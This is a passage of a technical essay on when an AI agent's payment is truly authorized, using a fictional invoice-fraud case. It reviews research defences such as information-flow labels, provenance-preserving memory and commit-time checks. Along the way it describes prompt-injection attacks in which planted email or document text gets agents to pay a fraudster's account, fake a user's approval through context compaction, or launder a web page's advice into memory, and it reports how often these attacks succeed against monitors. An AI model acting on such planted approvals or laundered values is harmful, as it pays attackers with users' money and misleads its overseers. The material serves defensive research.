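The word "read" also needs a stricter meaning in a conversation. In a program, people can read whatever its labels permit. The Birch user has permission to open every email in the mailbox, including the fraudulent one, so by that standard they could have read the account number in Case 2. In a conversation, the user should count as able to read the number only if the harness displayed it as part of the proposal they were answering, or if they typed it themselves. With both changes, the rule is that nobody can endorse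 what they could not have seen, which rejects Case 2 and admits Case 3.

This version is an analogy, and the proofs for programs do not cover it. Cecchetti and colleagues check an entire program before it runs and reject it if any endorsement breaks the rule. Each endorsement is an explicit command that names a value and its new label. A user who types "yes" names neither, so a person or a model has to interpret the message before any rule can apply. The harm also differs, because Bob exploits a secret and the Birch fraudster does not need one. The analogy gives a clear test for Case 2, but the argument against that payment depends at least as much on O'Neill's point about consent to a description.

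Displaying the account number also doesn't stop the attacker from influencing the user's decision. In Case 3, the agent writes its proposal after reading the fraudulent email and may repeat the email's explanation for the new account, in which case the user's only evidence about the change comes from the attacker.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, guard against this by making endorsement robust, so that a value cannot influence its own review. In their agent, a component that has no access to the value first uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be. Ordinary code then compares the expected value with the actual one. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choice through it. For a Birch payment, the trusted source could be the supplier records, which would not match the fraudulent account. A genuine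 change of bank would also fail the comparison, so someone would still have to confirm it with Birch.

An attacker might also get a value endorsed in stages. Suppose the agent copies the new account number into the supplier records during the first turn, and the user later approves a payment to "the account on file". The approval appears to rely on a trusted record, but nobody decided to trust the number when the agent recorded it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a safeguard for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. Endorsing a value marks it permanently, and the program halts if it tries to endorse a marked value again. This prevents a later endorsement from relying on a careless earlier one.

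### A deceived user who gives an explicit order

In Case 4, the user types the payee, the amount and the fraudulent account number. The instruction is complete and does not rely on an agent-written description that could have left something out. The payment is authorized even though the user is mistaken about whose account it is, because authorization requires only that someone entitled to permit this exact payment has permitted it.

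The user's consent would be defective by the standards of medical ethics. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* lists five common components of informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. Many scholars hold that disclosure is not enough if the person does not understand it. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on disabled people's liberty, discusses the philosopher Tom Dougherty's similar principle that people can give valid consent only if they are in a good enough position to decide. A user who believes that a fraudster's account belongs to Birch is in a poor position to decide on a payment to it. The same is true in Case 3, where the agent discloses the number accurately but the user misunderstands its significance.

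*Advance research directives* describes a rival view in which consent is a declaration made to others, like a promise, and its validity does not depend on how much the speaker understands. The declaration also releases third parties from their duty to stop the action.

Whichever view is right for medicine, the second is closer to what a payment system can check. A harness can record what it displayed and what the user typed, but not what the user believed. If authorization required true beliefs about every relevant fact, no system could establish it, and a bookkeeper could disown any payment that turned out badly. Kodathala and colleagues likewise require an approval to cover exactly the action that runs, and acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action that the system displays truthfully.

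A system can therefore correctly determine that the user authorized the payment in Case 4 and still have good reason to interrupt. The account differs from the one in the supplier records and matches a number in a single unverified email. Telling the user this gives them a fact they would want before the payment goes through, without questioning their authority to make it. If they confirm the payment anyway, the agent may proceed.

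It is risky to assume that the model will raise the matter unprompted. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models by adding plausible suggestions to users' messages, each recommending an unsuitable tool. The agent called the suggested tool in 36.3 per cent of cases when the user sounded confident and 27.7 per cent when the user sounded unsure. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and none of the suggestions concerned a fraudulent account, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would miss the Birch fraud.

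Refusal has fewer requirements than consent. *Contentment is not consent* notes that an objection has force even if the person could not have given valid consent, because someone who refuses is only declining to let others act. A Birch user can stop a payment by saying "hold on" without understanding the payment or even knowing that it is pending. A system that cannot tell whether a message permits a payment should assume it does not.

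### Delegation without exact knowledge

The rule that users can approve only what they could have seen conflicts with a common reason for using an agent, which is to avoid dealing with details. Someone who says "handle the invoices" doesn't want to check every account number and relies on the agent to fill them in, as an employer relies on a bookkeeper. On this view, the user in Case 2 did authorize the payment, because "go ahead" meant that the agent should do whatever was necessary to pay the bill.

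The demand for detail also has no obvious stopping point. A bank transfer has a date, a reference, a fee and a route through other banks, and few people could describe all of these for any transfer they have made. O'Neill, who argued that consent covers only specific propositions, accepted in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that complete, wholly specific consent is an illusion. Asking for more approvals can even leave users knowing less. Seip and colleagues warn that people start to approve repeated requests without checking them.

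People seem to accept broad consent, at least in medicine, though they consider consent more valid when it is based on specific information. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, the validity of a woman's consent to donate her eggs to research. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none.

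This is a good argument against requiring exact knowledge of every payment, but it does not show that the user authorized the payment in Case 2. An employer who leaves the account number to a bookkeeper expects the bookkeeper to take it from a reliable source. Similarly, a user who says "go ahead" may let the agent choose the remaining details, but does not let whoever sent the latest email choose them. At most, the user authorized the agent to pay Birch, and a transfer to the fraudster does not pay Birch. Cases 3 and 4 are different because the user approved the account itself.

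Users can delegate without approving each payment if they state the limits in advance. Kodathala and colleagues define such a standing permission precisely. It covers only actions that match every argument the user approved, apart from any that the user explicitly left open within a bound. It also has an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. The Birch user could permit any payment that meets all of these conditions:

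- the payee is in the supplier records
- the account is the one on record for that payee
- the amount is at most 5,000 euros
- the agent has made fewer than 20 payments under this permission
- the month has not ended

The agent could then pay Birch's invoice to the genuine account without asking. The permission would not cover a payment to the new account, so the agent would have to ask the user about the change. The user needs to know the limits but not any account numbers.

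The limits also restrict what an attacker can achieve. Garby and colleagues note that if a program endorses only values from a fixed list of n, each endorsement lets through at most log₂ n bits of an attacker's choice. If the records contain 40 suppliers, an attacker who controls the choice of payee has about 5.3 bits of influence, so they can pick any of the 40 but can't add another. A forged invoice might still cause an early or duplicate payment to a real supplier. This bound doesn't apply if the program copies an account number from an email without checking it against a list, because the attacker can write any number.

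Sometimes the user delegates a detail to a document. In AgentDojo's banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the file supplies the account. Garby and colleagues conclude that no formal rule makes this account trustworthy. The agent may rely on it because the user decided, before the agent read the file, to have the agent pay what the file says. If the bill is fraudulent, the payment is authorized but mistaken, as in Case 4. In the Birch example, the user originally asked only for a summary, so that request doesn't authorize the agent to rely on the emails in the same way.

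Standing permissions work less well for people who don't want to state limits, and "handle it" states none. Seip and colleagues' agent returns underspecified tasks to the user before starting, because without a clear expectation it has nothing to check a value against. A system could infer the limits from the user's earlier words, but its classifier might find permission the user never gave. For payments, a cautious default would let "handle it" cover only accounts already on record.

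*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agents with older settings, where a person consents to one action and the consent ends once that action is done. In a long task with several agents, consent without a clear scope can spread indefinitely to parties the user never had in mind. If the user withdraws consent partway through, another agent may still act on it.

### Conditions for valid later authorization

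*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a person reviewing an agent's action should know what they originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Confirmation screens can supply this information, but a system also needs a test for whether the resulting approval is valid. A later message authorizes an effect if someone entitled to permit the effect wrote the message, the message expresses permission, and it meets four conditions:

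- Awareness: the user typed the details that the permission relies on, or the harness displayed them in the proposal the user was answering. For a standing permission, these details are its limits.
- Specificity: the message, together with the proposal or earlier instruction it refers to, fixes the target and every argument that matters, or explicitly leaves an argument open within a bound.
- Scope: the effect matches everything the user fixed and stays within every bound, and any detail left open comes from a source the user agreed to rely on.
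- Currency: at commit, the user has not withdrawn the permission, it has not expired or run out of uses, and the facts it depends on have not changed.

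## Recording where a plan came from, and how the record is lost

A system may check, at the moment of payment, that any detail left open comes from a source the user agreed to rely on. This check requires a record that Birch's new account number came from an unverified email, even if the agent read that email several turns earlier. A harness that stores only roles has no such record, and ordinary steps such as summarizing a long conversation can erase even the roles.

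### Provenance of values, messages and plans

The provenance of a value, such as an account number, is the set of sources that the agent copied or computed it from. The provenance of a message includes every source that influenced any part of it, even text that doesn't appear in it. A plan needs a provenance record for each detail, such as the payee, amount and account, and another for the decision to act. An email that supplies none of the details may still be the reason the agent decides to pay.

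Message roles are too coarse to record where a plan came from because each message has only one. In Case 3, the agent's reply includes both the fraudster's account number and an amount from Birch's invoice, so the history records both under the assistant role. In Case 2, the reply leaves the number out, and the agent takes it from the stored email or from its own earlier reasoning. In both cases, a program that checks only the roles of the last two messages can detect that the assistant proposed a payment and the user agreed, but not that a stranger chose the account. The tool role has the same weakness because an email arrives as a single tool result, even though the mail server may have authenticated the sender's address while anyone could have written the body.

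### The propagation rule

Integrity labels are a simpler form of provenance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent from Microsoft that attaches such labels to messages, tool results and the individual arguments of tool calls. In the simplest version, a label is either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the lowest integrity among them:

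label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The join ⊔ gives U if any of the labels is U, and T otherwise. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the value, and the join merges these lists.

A harness can trace which inputs ordinary code used to produce a result, but it can't trace which parts of a language model's input shaped the output. FIDES therefore labels each output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's input. The table applies this rule to Case 2, leaving out the operator, who wrote the standing instructions.

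| Step | Possible writers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary of unpaid invoices | User | T |
| Agent decides to search the mailbox | User | T |
| Search returns the genuine invoice | Birch | U |
| Search returns the fraudulent email | Unknown sender | U |
| Agent proposes paying Birch 4,200 euros | User, Birch, unknown sender | U |
| User says "yes, go ahead" | User | T |
| Agent calls the payment tool with the new account | User, Birch, unknown sender | U |

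For tool calls with serious consequences, FIDES can require the label T on both the decision and every argument, so the harness would block this payment. The user's "yes" makes no difference, because it adds a trusted source to the history without removing any untrusted ones (T ⊔ U = U). The rule therefore also blocks the payment in Case 1. Unlike Gemini's original restriction, it still applies after the turn ends.

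The result is reliable only if data is labelled correctly on arrival. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The agent based this decision on the amounts of recent transactions, which were labelled T, although anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. A scheme that marks data as untrusted only where an attacker could hide an instruction might also trust Birch's new account number, since a number contains no instruction.

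### Over-tainting

The rule soon makes almost everything untrusted, a problem known as over-tainting. Once the Birch agent had searched the mailbox, for example, the harness would block even a payment to the genuine account, which the user had typed out in full. More detailed labels don't help much, because the list of possible writers grows with every email and web page.

Costa and colleagues tested the checks with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. A basic agent without checks let 152 attacks succeed. No attacks succeeded against the agent with checks, but it completed far fewer ordinary tasks in three of the four environments.

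| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Banking | Slack | Office suite | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 98.8 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.5 | 20.0 | 37.0 | 73.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 52.5 | 47.6 | 59.0 | 41.0 |

FIDES recovers some of these tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's input. When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the value, with its label, just before the call. The decision to make the call can then have the label T even if an argument has the label U. This allows more precise policies, such as one that accepts untrusted text in the body of a message but requires a trusted recipient.

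If the agent has to work with the text, a second model with no tools reads it and returns its answer in a new variable. Sometimes the planning model needs part of the answer to choose the next step, for example whether an email contains a meeting request. The harness can then restrict the answer to yes or no, which limits the attacker's influence on the plan to one bit.

FIDES still failed nearly half of the banking tasks, often by design. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file lowers the integrity of everything that follows. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points, and newer models may do better still. The protection also depends on the policy. When *A2M* (2026) applied FIDES-style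 labels to an agent running GLM-4.6, between 11.1 and 22.9 per cent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal.

### Forked conversations

FIDES builds the separation between the two models into its design, while Garby and colleagues give programmers the parts to build it themselves. In their LLMbda calculus, every conversation with a model has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. The command "fork" runs a step on a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result, and "clear" empties a conversation. A program can fork the conversation, clear the copy and have the model read an email there. The answer is labelled U, but the main conversation keeps the label T because the email never entered it.

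In the Birch example, the agent could read the mailbox in a fork and show the user a summary that never enters the main conversation. But if the user replies "yes, go ahead" in the next turn, the model can't interpret the reply without knowing what the summary proposed. The summary came from the emails, so if the harness adds it to the main conversation, everything afterwards is untrusted.

A harness could avoid this by storing the proposal as a record with separately labelled fields for the payee, amount and account, and treating the user's "yes" as an answer to that record. Neither evaluation tests this, since both use AgentDojo, which has no user messages after the first.

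Labels also persist when an agent retries a task. If its first attempt fails after it has read a web page, the error message may derive from that page, so the next attempt starts out untrusted. Randori, a demonstration agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in the calculus, avoids this by having a model write a program for the task and debug it on artificial data. The program accesses the real account only after it works on that data. It may contain endorsements, but the model writes these before it has seen any outside data.

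Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks when there was no attack. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent for Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent for MiMo-v2.5. There were only 16 tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

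### Implicit flows

In an implicit flow, untrusted text decides which step a program takes without appearing in that step. Suppose the Birch user tells the agent to pay the account on record today if the invoice is urgent, and otherwise do nothing. Every detail of the payment comes from a trusted source, but whoever wrote the email decides whether the agent pays.

A system that tracks labels only as a program runs can miss this. The program below is adapted from an example that Garby and colleagues used to show a flaw in CaMeL, another defence for agents. The value of "urgent" comes from an email and has the label U.

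```
pay := true
wait := true
if urgent then wait := false
if wait then pay := false
if pay then send the payment
```

If the email says the invoice is urgent, the program sets "wait" to false and labels it U, because the change depended on an untrusted condition. It then skips the fourth line, so "pay" stays true and keeps its label, T. Otherwise, "pay" becomes false and is still labelled T. The email determines the value of "pay" in both runs, but the label is T either way because the tracker updates labels only when an assignment runs and so misses the effect of skipping one.

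The LLMbda calculus prevents this with a program-counter label, which records the integrity of the conditions that led to the current step. The conversation is the only thing a program in the calculus can alter, and the program halts if a step that depends on an untrusted condition would add to a trusted conversation. Relabeling the conversation as untrusted isn't enough, because the conversation would keep its trusted label in a run that took the other branch, and the difference would reveal the condition. The same check would halt the payment program at its third line.

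Garby and colleagues prove that a trusted result depends only on trusted inputs, except that untrusted inputs can affect whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Because a model's responses are random, the theorem concerns probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of trusted results from two versions of a task that differ only in their untrusted inputs. Then

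Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible results, and div is the probability that the program never finishes. If the agent fails to finish 4 per cent of the time with one email and 2 per cent with another, Δ is at most 3 per cent.

For programs that use endorsement, the calculus still guarantees that secrets stay out of public results, but it no longer limits how untrusted data affects trusted results. If the Birch agent endorses an account number from an email, the theorem does not protect against the payment that follows.

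FIDES offers a more modest guarantee. Costa and colleagues prove that it controls data passed directly into tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. They argue that a stronger rule would essentially ban publicly visible actions once the agent had read a secret. How much an implicit flow matters depends on the options it selects between. For example, an email that can only trigger a genuine payment early does far less harm than one that can determine which account is paid.

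### Context compaction

Labels are useful in a later turn only if they survive until then. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested how nine open-source coding harnesses handle compaction, in which a model replaces a long conversation with a summary. Five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first flatten the conversation into a single text, with written labels to separate the user's words from tool output. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) give the summarizing model separate messages with their roles attached.

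Dabirsiaghi planted text in a document that the agent would read. The text resembled a message from the user and falsely claimed that the user had already approved a certain command. Each harness's own summarization method was then run 15 times in total across three models. In the five harnesses that flatten the conversation, 87 to 100 per cent of summaries attributed the approval to the user, compared with none of the 60 summaries from the four harnesses that keep roles. With only 15 runs per harness, the true rate for any one of those four could still be as high as about 20 per cent. Their summaries often kept the claim but attributed it to a document.

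This can happen even when the summarizing model follows its instructions. Its job is to record what the user has approved, but the flattened text does not reliably show who wrote each line.

In a test of the complete pi program, the agent read the document, inspected the command and declined to run it. After compaction, the user wrote "ok, what's next?", and the agent ran the command in three of six sessions. In five comparable sessions without the planted line, it asked for approval instead. As in Case 1, the user's message gives no new permission, but here a false record appears to supply it.

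In a separate test, agents were as likely to act on a planted approval as on a genuine one. With either kind, they ran the command in five of five short conversations and two of five long ones. A thorough security review by the agent earlier in the conversation did help. In tests that included one, the agent ran the command in only 1 of 40 runs with planted text. The runs were few and the command was harmless, so these figures are a rough guide to how often real attacks would succeed.

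Ordinary code destroys the record, so changing that code can preserve it. The simplest fix is to keep each message's role attached. A harness that has to flatten the conversation can instead alter any text in tool output that looks like a role label, so that the summarizing model can't mistake it for a real one. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same words without making them resemble a user message, pi's summaries attributed them to the user in 6 per cent of runs instead of 87 per cent. Dabirsiaghi also recommends storing a source with each statement in the summary and not giving the summary the user role.

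The harness can also check the summary afterwards, because it still has the user's real messages. Requiring an exact match rejected 72 to 100 per cent of legitimate statements, since good summaries paraphrase. In a better version, the harness keeps a statement attributed to the user but marks it as unattributed if it is closer to untrusted text than to anything the user wrote. This caught 77 per cent of false attributions and wrongly marked 2 per cent of legitimate content. Instructing the summarizing model to ignore injected commands stopped only 13 to 25 per cent. The 77 per cent is probably optimistic because nobody tried to evade the check, for instance by imitating the user's phrasing. The legitimate statements also came from only four sessions.

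### Lost qualifications

Keeping roles attached protects what goes into the summary, but the summary is still prose. It may correctly state that, according to an unverified email, Birch has a new account. The next summary may then leave out "according to an unverified email".

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how often this happens without an attacker. Models received notes that an action was authorized but that nobody had verified the authorization. Models summarizing the notes lost the qualification in 10 to 13 per cent of outputs, and models compressing them for storage in memory lost it in 36 to 90 per cent.

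Hu then passed notes about 40 risky actions through a summarizer and a memory compressor to a monitor, a model that decides whether to allow each action. Three monitors approved 0 to 5 per cent of the actions when the qualification was intact, and 57 to 81 per cent after the notes had been through both steps. These monitors were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, but approval also rose with two hosted models when Hu deleted the qualification by hand, from 6 to 98.5 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48 to 99.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini.

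Better summaries only partly solved the problem. Even with a summarizer that preserved wording about verification 98 per cent of the time, the monitors approved 43 to 48 per cent of the risky actions. Warnings in prose can also make a monitor too cautious, and one monitor refused every safe request when the warning was present. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that a summarizer cannot paraphrase it away.

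### Long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory usually stores short notes instead of whole conversations. A model writes these notes in a step called consolidation, which can change who an idea seems to come from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page advises resuming a certain workflow for future monitor setup. The model stores this advice as "user workflow memory", and a later task treats it as the user's habit. The text no longer looks like an injection, so a filter that searches for suspicious wording has little to find. In the Birch example, the fraudulent email could become a note that the user pays Birch at the new account.

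Xu and colleagues propose that rewriting may never increase authority. Each claim q in a memory m has at most the authority of its least trusted source:

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o is a source of q }

The only exception is a confirmation that the platform itself recorded for the same user, target, type of action and scope. Writing "user-confirmed" in a memory's text has no effect, because the harness stores the source and trust level in separate fields that the model cannot edit.

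Before a tool call runs, the system finds the memories that support the call's arguments. If several match, it uses the least trusted one, so a confirmed memory about one supplier cannot count as support for another supplier's account. Reading requires little authority, while payments, messages and password changes require a recorded confirmation.

Without this defence, attacks based on memories written by Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 93.3 per cent of synthetic cases and 49.0 per cent of cases adapted from AgentDojo. With it, none succeeded, and every legitimate action with a confirmation went ahead. The score was perfect largely because the defence checked for a recorded confirmation, which the test gave to legitimate actions but not to attacks. The paper's tests with damaged records are more informative. When 10 per cent of confirmations were forged, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. When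 20 per cent of source records were missing, the system stopped every attack but allowed only 81.4 per cent of legitimate actions.

Stored memories can also misrepresent where content came from even when few attacks succeed. With Qwen2.5-3B, attacks succeeded in only 8.3 per cent of the AgentDojo cases, but 99.0 per cent of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's own history or something similar. The agent could still act on these memories in a later task, as could a more compliant model.

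*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways the untrusted origin of content can be lost. The agent can paraphrase the content, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several planted items can appear to confirm one another. If the agent had copied the new account number from the email into Birch's supplier records, those records would be an example of a trusted tool repeating untrusted content.

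Louck's system assigns authority when the agent first stores an item, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from the item can have no more authority than the item itself, including the output of a trusted tool that received it as input. An untrusted value can support an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorizes that exact action. For Birch's new account, the two sources might be an internal register and the bank, but not two emails. The idea goes back to K. J. Biba's integrity model of 1977, in which low-integrity inputs may not raise the trust placed in an item.

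Louck compared five approaches across eight models. The attacks either used a stored memory directly or first disguised its origin in one of the three ways.

| Basis for allowing an action | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Disguised attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 68 |
| How trustworthy the content looks | 0 | 68 |
| Recorded links to earlier items | 0 | 47 |
| Labels that cover one session only | 84 | 68 |
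| Authority fixed by origin | 0 | 0 |

The origin-based system also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When they had not confirmed a legitimate action, the system asked the user instead of acting automatically. Louck tested the rule on a small version of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, using a model checker, a program that explores every possible state. None of the 3,270 reachable states broke the rule.

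Louck built the competing defences as representatives of their types, so the comparison does not test the original products. The session-only version, for instance, assumes that everything in memory is clean. FIDES can label data that a tool writes to storage, so a version that treated memory as part of that storage would keep the label.

Both memory defences also depend on correct labels at the start. If an attacker controls a trusted channel, the system records the attacker's data as trusted. In Louck's tests, requiring two sources protected against one compromised source, but 67 per cent of attacks succeeded when two sources were independently compromised.

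### The five cases with a complete record

Suppose the Birch agent avoids all these losses. It keeps a source for every value, carries the labels through compaction and memory, and hides the emails from the planning model so that they don't taint the whole conversation. It then allows a payment only if the account number is labeled T.

| Case | Source of the account number | Label | Payment allowed? | Did the user authorize it? |
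|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent email | U | No | No |
| 2 | Fraudulent email | U | No | No |
| 3 | Fraudulent email | U | No | Yes |
| 4 | User's message | T | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Supplier records | T | Yes | Not any more |

The rule gives the wrong answer in Case 3, because the account number has the same provenance as in Case 2. Displaying the number doesn't change where it came from, so the user's "yes" has to endorse it. In Case 5, every source is trustworthy, but the approval no longer holds. Even in Case 4, the agent has evidence only that the user typed the number, not that the user copied it from the fraudulent email.

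A trusted label doesn't give permission either. The supplier records may contain 40 genuine accounts, all labeled T, when the user has asked to pay only one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for stored information in general. A system may be allowed to keep a document or remember a preference, but not to treat either as authorization for a tool call.

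## Approvals that no longer hold when the action runs

A complete provenance record fails in Case 5. The account number comes from the supplier records, so its label is T, but either the user withdraws the approval or Birch's record changes before the money moves. Provenance shows where a value came from, which does not change when a permission lapses. Case 5 is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which a condition holds when a program checks it but not when the program relies on it.

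### The file-access race

Some Unix programs run with more privileges than the people who start them. When such a program has to write to a file that its user names, it may first call "access" to check whether the user may write to the file, then call "open" to open it. The operating system looks up the name separately for each call, so between the two an attacker can replace the file with a symbolic link, a name that points to another file, such as the system's password list. The program then opens the password list with its own privileges, although the user had no right to change it.

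*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces such flaws to a change in "the binding of a name to an object" between uses of the name. Drew Dean and Alan Hu later proved that no portable method removes the access-then-open race with certainty unless the operating system offers different calls. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. A program can get a direct reference to the object early and never look up the name again, or it can use a call that checks and acts in a single step.

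A payment agent looks up the account for a supplier, such as Birch, in the supplier records. If it does this when it asks for approval and again when it pays, a change to the records in between redirects the money. Fixing the account number at the time of approval prevents this, but the agent may then pay into an account that Birch has closed. The agent therefore has to keep the approved number and, just before paying, check that it is still correct.

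### Changes between tool calls and between looking and clicking

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of these, a later call assumes that something an earlier call read, such as an inbox or a calendar, has not changed.

In tests of three remedies with GPT-4o, rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looks for risky pairs of calls caught 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. Fusing two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average time between them from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds.

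With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained the fault fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The first figure is surprisingly low, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. Perhaps it includes only the faults the monitor could detect, because 14 per cent of the 55 vulnerable plans is about 8 plans, or 12 per cent of all 66. The shorter gap is the clearer result, though it only leaves less time for a change and does not detect one.

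Web pages also change while an agent is deciding where to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one test, the user wants a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks "buy". In another, a subscription box appears on top of the link that the agent has chosen. Jiang and colleagues define the fault by comparing the page's state at the check, s_c, with its state at use, s_u:

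s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action a refers to when the page is in state s. The same click can therefore be right in one state and wrong in another.

All ten agents were fooled by changed prices and by items that expire, such as one-time passwords. Three of them, which select page elements by identity instead of screen position, resisted the boxes and moving adverts.

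The researchers then gave one agent a monitor that watches the page during planning and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, but passed all of them with it, in ten runs each. A written warning in the prompt made no difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. Simulated attackers who tried to change the page during that gap succeeded in 2 or 3 of 1,000 attempts, depending on their strategy.

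### Deciding which changes matter

The browser monitor also stops the agent when a harmless advert refreshes. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on a database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. They compared a version check, which blocks the action if the record's version number has risen since the agent read it, with a predicate check, which looks again at the specific facts that make the action permissible.

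In 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, the version check blocked 80 per cent of the actions and the predicate check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. A version check on Birch's record would stop the payment because somebody had corrected a phone number, while a predicate check on the account would allow it.

A predicate check covers only the facts its author thought to list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the declared conditions, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, and the predicate check missed all five. The version check caught the three that altered the record.

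The source of the version number also matters. No unsafe write got through when the harness used the number it had recorded, but 4.9 per cent of decisions led to one when it used the number in the model's request. This is because a model that gets the old version number wrong can happen to write the new one.

### Five conditions at commit

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment of commit, there must be at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect. A justification has five parts:

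- A live grant: an approval that names the whole effect and that nobody has withdrawn.
- Current premises: the facts that the approval depended on, such as the state of Birch's record, still hold.
- Ready dependencies: anything that had to happen first, such as a second person's approval, has happened.
- An exact binding: the request that is about to run matches the approved effect in its target, operation and content.
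- An eligible path: the route by which the request arrived is still open. For example, nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow that produced it.

Different systems often hold these facts. One service may hold approvals while another holds supplier records, and the harness tracks which parts of a task it has cancelled. Each system signs its own claims, and the model can pass on references to those claims but cannot create or alter them.

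Leaving out the checks on format and signatures, a justification J for an effect c is valid if

Valid(J, c) = Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

Here g, P, O, b and e are the five parts in the order above. The effect may go ahead if at least one J is valid. For example, if two managers have each approved a payment in full, the payment may still go ahead after one of them withdraws approval.

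Coherent(J) requires all the claims to belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket example that also applies to the Birch payment. Suppose the user approves the payment while Birch's record is at version 7. A colleague then adds a note that the delivery was incomplete, which moves the record to version 8. The user sees the note and approves the same payment again, then has doubts and withdraws the new approval, but nobody remembers to cancel the old one.

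| | First approval | Second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Record's version when the user approved | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No |
| Does it match the current record, version 8? | No | Yes |

A careless system checks for a live approval and finds the first one. It then checks separately for an approval that matches the current record and finds the second. Every claim it used was genuine and current, so it pays, even though the only live approval dates from before the note.

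The careless system checks only that each condition is met by some justification, whereas the rule requires a single justification to meet them all. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that, under the rule, every accepted effect has a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services issuing claims are honest and never reuse an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. The error of accepting different justifications for different conditions has appeared only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody knows how common it is in practice.

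### Checking and acting in one step

A complete check can still fail if something changes between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that reads and checks a record, then writes to it in a separate step. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 per cent did. A separate check therefore protects well against accidental changes but very little against an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

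Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the service that makes the effect final must validate the justification in the same atomic operation as the write. Databases can do this by locking the record or attaching a condition to the write. An earlier check by the harness is still useful for refusing bad requests, but its result is provisional.

Ensuring that an approval still holds is harder when one service stores the approval and another stores the resource, because neither can lock the other's data. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the ticket stayed the same while its owner withdrew the approval. A change conditional on the ticket's version still went through every time. Rereading both services before making the change blocked it if the owner had already withdrawn the approval, but not if the owner withdrew it after the rereading.

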